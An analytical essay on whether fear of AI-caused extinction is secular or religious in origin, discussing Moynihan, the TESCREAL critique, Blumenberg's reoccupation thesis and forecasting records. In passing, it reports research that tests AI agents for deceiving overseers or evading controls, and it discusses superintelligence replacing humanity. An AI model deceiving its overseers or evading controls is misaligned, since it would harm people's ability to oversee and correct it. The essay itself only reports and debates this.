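The prediction that AI will kill everyone counts as secular, because the good and the wicked die alike and their deaths resolve no moral question. But people can tell the same story in less secular ways. Landau-Taylor notes that popular doom stories tend to show industrial civilisation perishing by its own hubris, and presenting an AI catastrophe as punishment for human pride makes it a moral judgement. Others see the machines as our heirs. According to Religion News Service, an early website of the effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go as fast as possible, declared "no affinity for biological humans" and aimed "to preserve the light of technocapital". To someone who believes that, the end of humanity looks more like a fulfilment than a loss, because the most valuable thing survives.

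The prediction that aligned AI will end death and conflict looks millenarian, as Moynihan acknowledges in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* (2024). It promises a perfected age that will never end. Whether human action can change the outcome is a poor test for telling this prediction from a religious one. Engineers have to bring the perfected age about and may fail, whereas God can't fail, but another Religion News Service article points out that both kinds of story tend to contain an "if": believers escape if they keep the faith, and humanity escapes if engineers succeed in aligning the AI.

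Existential risk, unlike extinction, includes the loss of a hoped-for future. Some people believe that humanity's potential includes abolishing death and settling the galaxy, and they might call it an existential catastrophe if humanity lived on in modest comfort without doing either. Nobody would fear that outcome without first hoping for something close to paradise, so this part of existential risk does depend on a millenarian hope. Other lost futures don't, since a permanent tyranny would be terrible even if nobody had expected paradise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes that "existential risk" should primarily mean the risk of extinction, which Moynihan's argument does cover. But the new definition wouldn't change the motives of people who dread extinction mainly because it would prevent paradise.

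### Torres and Gebru on AI futurism

Émile Torres accepts that the idea of extinction is modern but still calls AI futurism a religion. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru introduced the acronym TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them look forward to a future transformed by technology. Torres told Religion News Service that the movements promise immortality, a paradise without suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens". People who die too early can have their bodies frozen in the hope of resurrection.

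These parallels concern the promised paradise, not the danger, so they are consistent with a secular account of extinction. Torres, a leading critic of AI futurism as a religion, also fears that AI will cause human extinction, and presumably doesn't consider that fear religious. In the same interview, Torres said that the best outcome of the race to build human-level AI is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

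Torres overreaches by also finding echoes of the final judgement in visions of an AI apocalypse. According to Torres's own history, Christians expected humanity to be transformed, not terminated, and a machine that killed everybody would not be judging them. Torres used to distinguish more sharply between the two kinds of ending. In an article written around 2015 for IEET, a technology think tank, Torres complained that many religious people were "preoccupied with the wrong apocalypses" and ignored the risks that researchers warned about.

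Torres and Gebru also argue that much of the drive to build human-level AI rests on values with roots in eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. Moynihan's contrast can't answer this, because eugenicists claimed the authority of science. Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, has a better reply in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026). She argues that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, so links to it are too widespread to discredit one movement. She also doesn't think that calling something a secular religion should end the argument. She calls the label "not a gotcha but a guidepost", which scholars can follow to places where people expect miracles from a coming age.

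Other critics object that the bundle groups together views that are too different. The philosopher Seth Lazar told Religion News Service that the framework is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a writer from the rationalist community, thinks it is dishonest to group that community with the investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people who work on AI safety think it could kill everyone. Applying the same label to both views doesn't show that a particular person's fear comes from faith in paradise.

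### Conduct

People can hold a secular belief fanatically, so Moynihan's argument does little to answer the charge that people who fear AI behave like devotees. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", although Religion News Service reports that AI safety advocates overwhelmingly denounced the attack. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told the outlet that pessimists and accelerationists resemble rival denominations, each confident that its view of AI "justifies almost anything". In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he also finds rituals, moral codes and threats of damnation in the tech world.

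Moynihan's distinction between prophecy and forecasting gives a standard for judging how forecasters behave, but each forecaster has to meet it individually. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid AI progress, added a note after critics took its title as a firm date, explaining that 2027 had been the team's single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2032. This could be good forecasting, since it tells readers which dates to check. Landau-Taylor sees such notes as part of a familiar cycle in which careful authors hedge, the public remembers only the vivid story, and nobody ever has to admit an error.

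O'Sullivan's complaint about power does not depend on a link between fear of AI and the Book of Revelation. His best evidence is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of superintelligence gives way whenever it conflicts with profit. This plausibly explains executives who warn about AI while racing to build it, but it explains much less about Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wants them all to stop.

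### Track record

The failed predictions are a more serious problem, because a method that has often produced false alarms deserves less trust. Moynihan's argument helps a little against Thelot, who cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events, most of them from the Abrahamic religions. If extinction is a different idea from apocalypse, and forecasters reach it by different methods, those failures give little reason to doubt forecasts about AI. But Landau-Taylor's list consists of secular predictions, so the objection from track record stands even if Moynihan is completely right. Landau-Taylor even distinguishes these predictions from millenarianism much as Moynihan would, because millenarians expected Christ to bring about a permanent utopia.

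A common reply is that nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction, so anyone who looks back will find only failed forecasts, however great the danger was.

This reply covers fewer cases than it seems to, because many of the failed predictions weren't about extinction. The biologist Paul Ehrlich popularised the theory that overpopulation would bring mass starvation in the 1970s, and billions of people would have survived to confirm it. O'Sullivan notes that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising that human-level AI is a couple of decades away, and everyone could see those dates pass. These failures are a reason to distrust confident dates, but we can learn more about present AI systems by testing them. Any doomsday preacher could also give this reply, so it can't show that one forecaster is more credible than another.

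Our survival is also some evidence about the risk, even though we couldn't have observed our own extinction. Philosophers discuss the case of a prisoner who faces a firing squad, hears the shots and finds that he is still alive. He could never have observed his own death, but he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If the risk of human extinction had been 10% a year since 1946, the chance of surviving 80 years would have been 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 4,600, so an estimate that high is very hard to believe. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been about 92%, and our survival hardly counts against that estimate. Philosophers still argue about how to reason in such cases. But if this is roughly right, our survival counts against prophets of imminent doom much more than against people who warn of a small, continuing risk. We can learn least from it about a new danger such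 as superintelligence, which people did not face in 1946.

Some warnings also look false because people acted on them. Landau-Taylor includes pollution among the predicted disasters that never happened. He then explains that most wealthy countries mandated cleaner industry in the 1970s, and that substitutes replaced the chemicals damaging the ozone layer.

### The genetic fallacy

The *genetic fallacy* is rejecting a belief because of where it came from, without examining the reasons for it. Thelot comes close to this by concluding that policymakers need not worry much about AI warnings because they resemble old prophecies. An example from physics shows what is wrong with that inference. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe began as a "primeval atom", and some of his colleagues thought this sounded suspiciously like Genesis. His religion had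 nothing to do with the theory's later acceptance. Most cosmologists accepted a version of it after 1965, when astronomers reported the faint radiation that a hot early universe would have left behind.

Judging an idea by its origins is a fallacy whether those origins are religious or secular. Even if Moynihan proved that the idea of extinction owes nothing to religion, that would not make AI more likely to kill people. The eugenicists' fear of degeneration was modern and secular, but it was mistaken. Origins matter indirectly when evidence is thin and forecasters must rely on judgement, because people who grew up with stories about the end of the world may believe such stories too easily. That is a reason to check their estimates carefully, but not to dismiss them. Landau-Taylor agrees that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. His main objection to the AI pessimists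 is that they slide from saying a catastrophe is possible to saying it will happen soon.

According to Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called fear of AI "Religion 2.0" and said that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment". This is no longer true, because researchers now give AI agents tasks in simulated settings to see whether they deceive their overseers or evade controls. The results can make the danger look greater or smaller.

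Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) show how to criticise the fear of AI without calling it a religion. They examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims with little support, speculative calculations of tipping points, and a tendency to describe AI in human terms. They collected the papers in September 2024, so their review can't settle how strong the evidence is now. But answering their criticism would require better evidence about AI, which the history of the idea of extinction can't provide.

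## Why did Moynihan qualify his own claim in 2024?

Moynihan came to think that religious expectations can distort how people talk about existential risk, and that they may have distorted the end of his own book. He said so in a February 2024 essay for Noema magazine, *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. Four years earlier he had denied that apocalypse and existential risk were related, and his article *Existential risk and human extinction* (2020) described a transition from religious apocalypticism to "secular, scientific prognosis".

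Moynihan qualified his claim in response to the turmoil at OpenAI in November 2023. Commentators had begun to call the quarrel between people who want to speed AI up and people who want to slow it down a "religious schism". He wanted to acknowledge whatever the debate had inherited from theology, and then work out what to do about it. He wasn't trying to discredit AI safety, and he calls the risks "very real".

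### The parallels with theology

Moynihan begins with the idea of perfection. The Greek word for "perfect", *teleios*, is related to *telos*, an end, and *teleute*, a finish or death. To perfect something in this sense is to complete it, not necessarily to make it good, so even a murderer can be perfect. The Neoplatonists, philosophers of late antiquity, held that a soul reaches perfection by losing everything that makes it separate. Christian thinkers then applied this idea to all of history, which would reach its goal when humanity as we know it passed away. Moynihan sees the same pattern in predictions that intelligence will improve itself to its limit and leave us behind.

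Christians disagreed about whether to welcome this. In the fourth century Gregory of Nyssa warned against "arriving too quickly at the limit of perfection". The medieval Brethren of the Free Spirit supposedly tried to become divine by throwing off all moral restraint, and Moynihan calls them "the spiritual accelerationists of their day". Much of what we know about them comes from their accusers, so they may have been less extreme than this suggests. Moynihan's best modern example is the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who believed that technological civilisation was building a planetary brain, and that completing it would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

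The evidence from language is weaker. Moynihan says that words for spiritual perfection also mean "extinction" across the Indo-European languages, and gives examples from Sanskrit, Pali and Arabic. Arabic isn't an Indo-European language, and if Buddhists and Muslims made the same connection, it is less likely to be a specifically Christian inheritance. Also, not all accelerationists expect humanity to disappear. The Immanent Frame quotes Marc Andreessen's manifesto, in which he looks forward to "becoming fully human" through AI.

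The second parallel is between God's power and AI. The late medieval theologians who asked how God could have made the world differently distinguished his "ordered" power, meaning what he has chosen to do within the moral and natural laws he established, from his "absolute" power, meaning everything he could do. Moynihan compares this with the distinction between aligned and unaligned AI. He also compares a God of sheer power with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary superintelligence that destroys the world to make more paperclips.

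This comparison is loose because the theologians described one God who freely keeps to his own rules, whereas an aligned and an unaligned AI would be two systems with different goals. A closer match would be the difference between what one AI system does and what it could do, which matters to anyone deciding whether to rely on its restraint.

Moynihan also sees the Christian millennium in the hope that an aligned AI system would know enough to answer every important question, or at least end disagreement.

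The principle of plenitude is the parallel that bears most directly on his own book. Theists once assumed that life filled the cosmos, while some people now see filling it as a goal for humanity and its machines. In *X-Risk*, people discover extinction by giving up plenitude, but in the essay Moynihan admits that the preference for a full universe has outlived the belief that it is full. Still, people can arrive at this preference without theology. Someone who thinks that one happy life is good may conclude that a trillion would be better.

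For most of these parallels, Moynihan gives little evidence that people who write about AI got their ideas from theologians. Few of the parallels would meet Ben Jones's standard, which requires a secular thinker to mention the religious source. Teilhard is the exception. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book, so there is at least one traceable route from a Jesuit's theology to modern futurism.

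### Löwith and Blumenberg

To explain how a secular idea can carry religious expectations, Moynihan turns to a dispute among German philosophers about progress. Karl Löwith argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that modern philosophies of history grew out of Christianity but had anti-Christian results. In his account, Christians replaced the Greeks' cyclical view of history with a single story ending in judgement and salvation, and Enlightenment writers dropped God but kept the story. Löwith's paper *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History* credits Voltaire with replacing God's will with human will and reason. Löwith thought the results could be terrible. He believed that the twelfth-century abbot Joachim of Fiore's hope for a third and final age within history had returned in the Third International and the Third Reich.

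Moynihan presents Löwith as trying to discredit progress by exposing its origins. Hans Blumenberg, Löwith's main opponent, read him the same way, but Griffioen (2020), in *Contested modernity*, thinks Blumenberg was attacking a straw man. In Griffioen's view, Löwith's real complaint was that modern people cannot choose between Christian faith, which puts salvation beyond history, and the reason of the Greeks, who never expected history to save anyone. If so, Löwith was not simply committing the genetic fallacy, because he had a separate argument against expecting salvation from history.

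Blumenberg first replied in a 1962 lecture and then in a 1966 book, published in English as *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983). He compared Löwith's claim to an accusation that someone has seized church property. The accuser should be able to identify the property and show that the Church originally owned it and that somebody else took it.

Blumenberg thought the charge against progress failed this test. Christians expected God to break into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect people to improve things from within, by doing more of what already works. Christians were also an unlikely source of modern optimism, since they soon came to fear the end, and the early Church prayed for its postponement. Blumenberg traced the idea of progress to more ordinary origins. Astronomers noticed that their measurements grew more accurate as they compared observations over longer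 periods. In the seventeenth century, critics began to argue that modern writers need not treat the ancients as permanent models.

Progress may have begun as a modest lesson from astronomy and literature, but nineteenth-century philosophers turned it into a law governing all of human history. Blumenberg explained this change as *reoccupation*.

### How reoccupation works

According to Blumenberg, Christianity taught people to ask what history as a whole means, a question that had not troubled the Greeks. It answered with a story that ran from the Creation to the Last Judgement. When European thinkers stopped relying on that story, they still felt obliged to answer the question, and progress was the best answer they had. Auguste Comte, for example, claimed that humanity passes through three stages, the last of them scientific. Astronomers' accumulating records could never have supported so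 large a conclusion. Blumenberg therefore defends the modest idea that methodical work can improve things, but rejects the grand idea that history is bound to improve.

Moynihan agrees, and puts most of the blame on the religion that made promises it couldn't keep. His example is Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who wrote with evident self-pity about the heat death of the universe. Moynihan thinks people feel robbed of an inheritance only if some part of them believes they deserved it. That may be true of Russell, but people also grieve for things nobody promised them.

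One can trace the same steps for existential risk, though Moynihan doesn't set them out one by one. Christians asked what finally becomes of everything good, and answered that God would preserve it. Believers in plenitude answered that nature would. Both guarantees lost their credibility. Meanwhile, scientists had developed a more limited idea, that certain events could kill everyone and that people might prevent some of them. Joseph Lalande, for example, needed no theory of humanity's purpose to calculate the chance of a comet striking the Earth. People overstretch this idea when they use it to say what humanity is for, such as filling the universe with minds, or when they expect one correct decision about AI to complete history. Moynihan calls ideas like existential risk "treacherously well-shaped" for filling the gap that religion left.

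Large stakes alone are not a sign of overstretching. If everyone dies, every human project ends, and a person can say so without holding any view about the meaning of history.

### Reason's vocation

Moynihan suspects that he overstretched the idea himself at the end of *X-Risk*, in a chapter whose title includes the words "Physical Salvation". He argues there that preventing extinction is the vocation of reason. He starts from Kant's view that rational beings make their own moral rules, so without rational beings there would be no moral rules. A rational being who takes its own principles seriously must therefore care whether reason survives, and because nature won't protect reason, we have to. Moynihan goes further and writes that, in a universe that tends towards sterility, it is immoral to abandon "the fight to maximise value" and submit to the forces of extinction.

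Two steps here are doubtful. Kant's rules might bind every rational being without requiring that rational beings always exist, just as the rules of chess bind anyone who plays but don't oblige anyone to keep the game going. And even if we must keep reason in existence, it doesn't follow that we must produce as much value as the universe can hold, a duty that sounds more like plenitude than like Kant.

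The philosopher Kritika Maheshwari, who reviewed the book, admires the argument. Most philosophers who write about extinction are consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and she credits Moynihan with a first step towards a Kantian alternative. But she doubts that explaining why rational beings care about extinction also justifies whatever they do to prevent it. If humanity could survive only by destroying all the non-rational life on Earth, a theory on which only rational nature has unconditional value might permit this, though many people would find it abhorrent. Survival might also require some people to sacrifice themselves for the rest. Kant thought that people have duties to themselves, and it is unclear how those duties would apply to humanity as a whole. She also asks whether Kant's respect for persons extends to people who do not exist yet, as it must if we owe it to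 them to bring them into existence.

Her hardest question is whether humanity's potential would survive if a "superrational" AI replaced us. If only reason matters, it is hard to see what would be lost. The book's closing argument would then give us no reason to object to Teilhard's evacuation of the old mankind, as long as something rational took our place. In the essay, Moynihan relies much less on reason in the abstract. He says that human values cannot exist apart from the particular histories that produced them, and he ends by saying that he likes humans "in their exuberant imperfection".

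In a single sentence looking back at what the book said about "some ultimate triumph of intellect over independent nature", Moynihan admits that he "might have committed such overstretching" himself. He doesn't identify a passage, but the line about maximising value fits the description well. The modest claim would have been that people should try to prevent extinction because nothing else will do it for them.

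### What he keeps and what he gives up

Moynihan still holds that extinction and apocalypse are different ideas, and that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. But he no longer claims that extinction and apocalypse are unrelated, since he now says that remnants of the idea of apocalypse "subtly contaminate" thinking about extinction. He does not seem to have revised this position since 2024.

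Qualifying the claim makes his reply to the critics easier to defend. A single example of religious influence, such as Mary Shelley's use of Revelation, would have refuted the old claim but is compatible with the new one. He can also accept that many people bring religious hopes to the subject without accepting that the danger is imaginary. Of the critics' four claims, he has partly conceded the ones about descent and shape. He has also given them a better way to argue about conduct, because they can now point to particular places where someone expects too much.

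The concession weakens part of Moynihan's argument. Many people who work on existential risk think that extinction would be uniquely bad because it would prevent trillions of future lives across the galaxy. This is close to the goal of a full cosmos that Moynihan now traces to theology. The contrast between extinction and apocalypse helps answer the charge that the warning that AI might kill everyone is religious, but it is a much weaker answer when the charge is made against this account of why extinction would be the worst thing that could happen.

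### Can anyone test Blumenberg's model?

Blumenberg set a demanding standard for anyone who calls a modern idea a religious one in disguise, but his own model is hard to check. Robert Wallace, his translator, explains that the questions people inherit are often felt needs that nobody has stated. A historian can't easily find an unstated need in a document, and almost any sweeping claim can be described as an answer to some old question. Blumenberg even applied the model to the early Christians, who felt they had to find a theory of the cosmos in Genesis to rival those of the Greeks.

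Other scholars noticed the problem. According to Griffioen, Löwith complained that by Blumenberg's own account nobody could meet the standard Blumenberg had set. The historian Laurence Dickey asked how we can tell which inherited needs are legitimate. Hans-Georg Gadamer and Jürgen Habermas doubted that Blumenberg had shown why lasting questions should explain history better than lasting ideas.

Some parts of the model can still be tested. It implies that the modest idea came first and people enlarged it later, and historians can check that order from dates. For existential risk the order is roughly right, since Lalande was calculating the danger from comets long before anyone described survival as a cosmic mission. The model also implies that people who grew up outside the monotheistic traditions should be less inclined to enlarge the idea. If researchers in China or Japan draw the same grand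 conclusions from the same evidence, Christianity probably isn't the explanation, although they may have picked up those conclusions from Western books. The need for such conclusions may simply be human. Blumenberg acknowledges that a question might reflect some deeper human interest, but he thinks this is much harder to show than that the question has lasted for a few centuries.

Moynihan doesn't need the whole model to be true, because anyone can check whether a claim about AI goes beyond the evidence for it, whatever tempted its author to make it.

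### "Survivable rather than solved"

Moynihan advises trying to make the world "survivable rather than solved", meaning resilient enough to last and free enough for people to disagree. He puts security against extinction first. He also warns against permanently fixing an AI to our present picture of what humans are and value, because every earlier picture turned out to be premature. He cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some great goods can't exist together, so every choice between them may involve an irreparable loss. More intelligence would not remove such conflicts.

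Moynihan doesn't want people to stop looking for better answers. He says we have to act as if a complete answer existed, since otherwise we would have no reason to change our minds when somebody shows we are wrong. But the complete answer should serve only as a "guiding light", because people who believe it is within reach may act rashly to secure it.

The advice is sensible, but Moynihan overstates one of his reasons for it. He says history will continue without a final state for as long as rational beings exist. Yet he also fears that people might use AI to irreversibly impose one set of values on the future. If they succeeded, rational beings could live on for millions of years with very little history left to make. A survivable world might also need a few permanent arrangements, such as a ban on some weapon. He doesn't explain how to tell those from the kind of permanence he fears.
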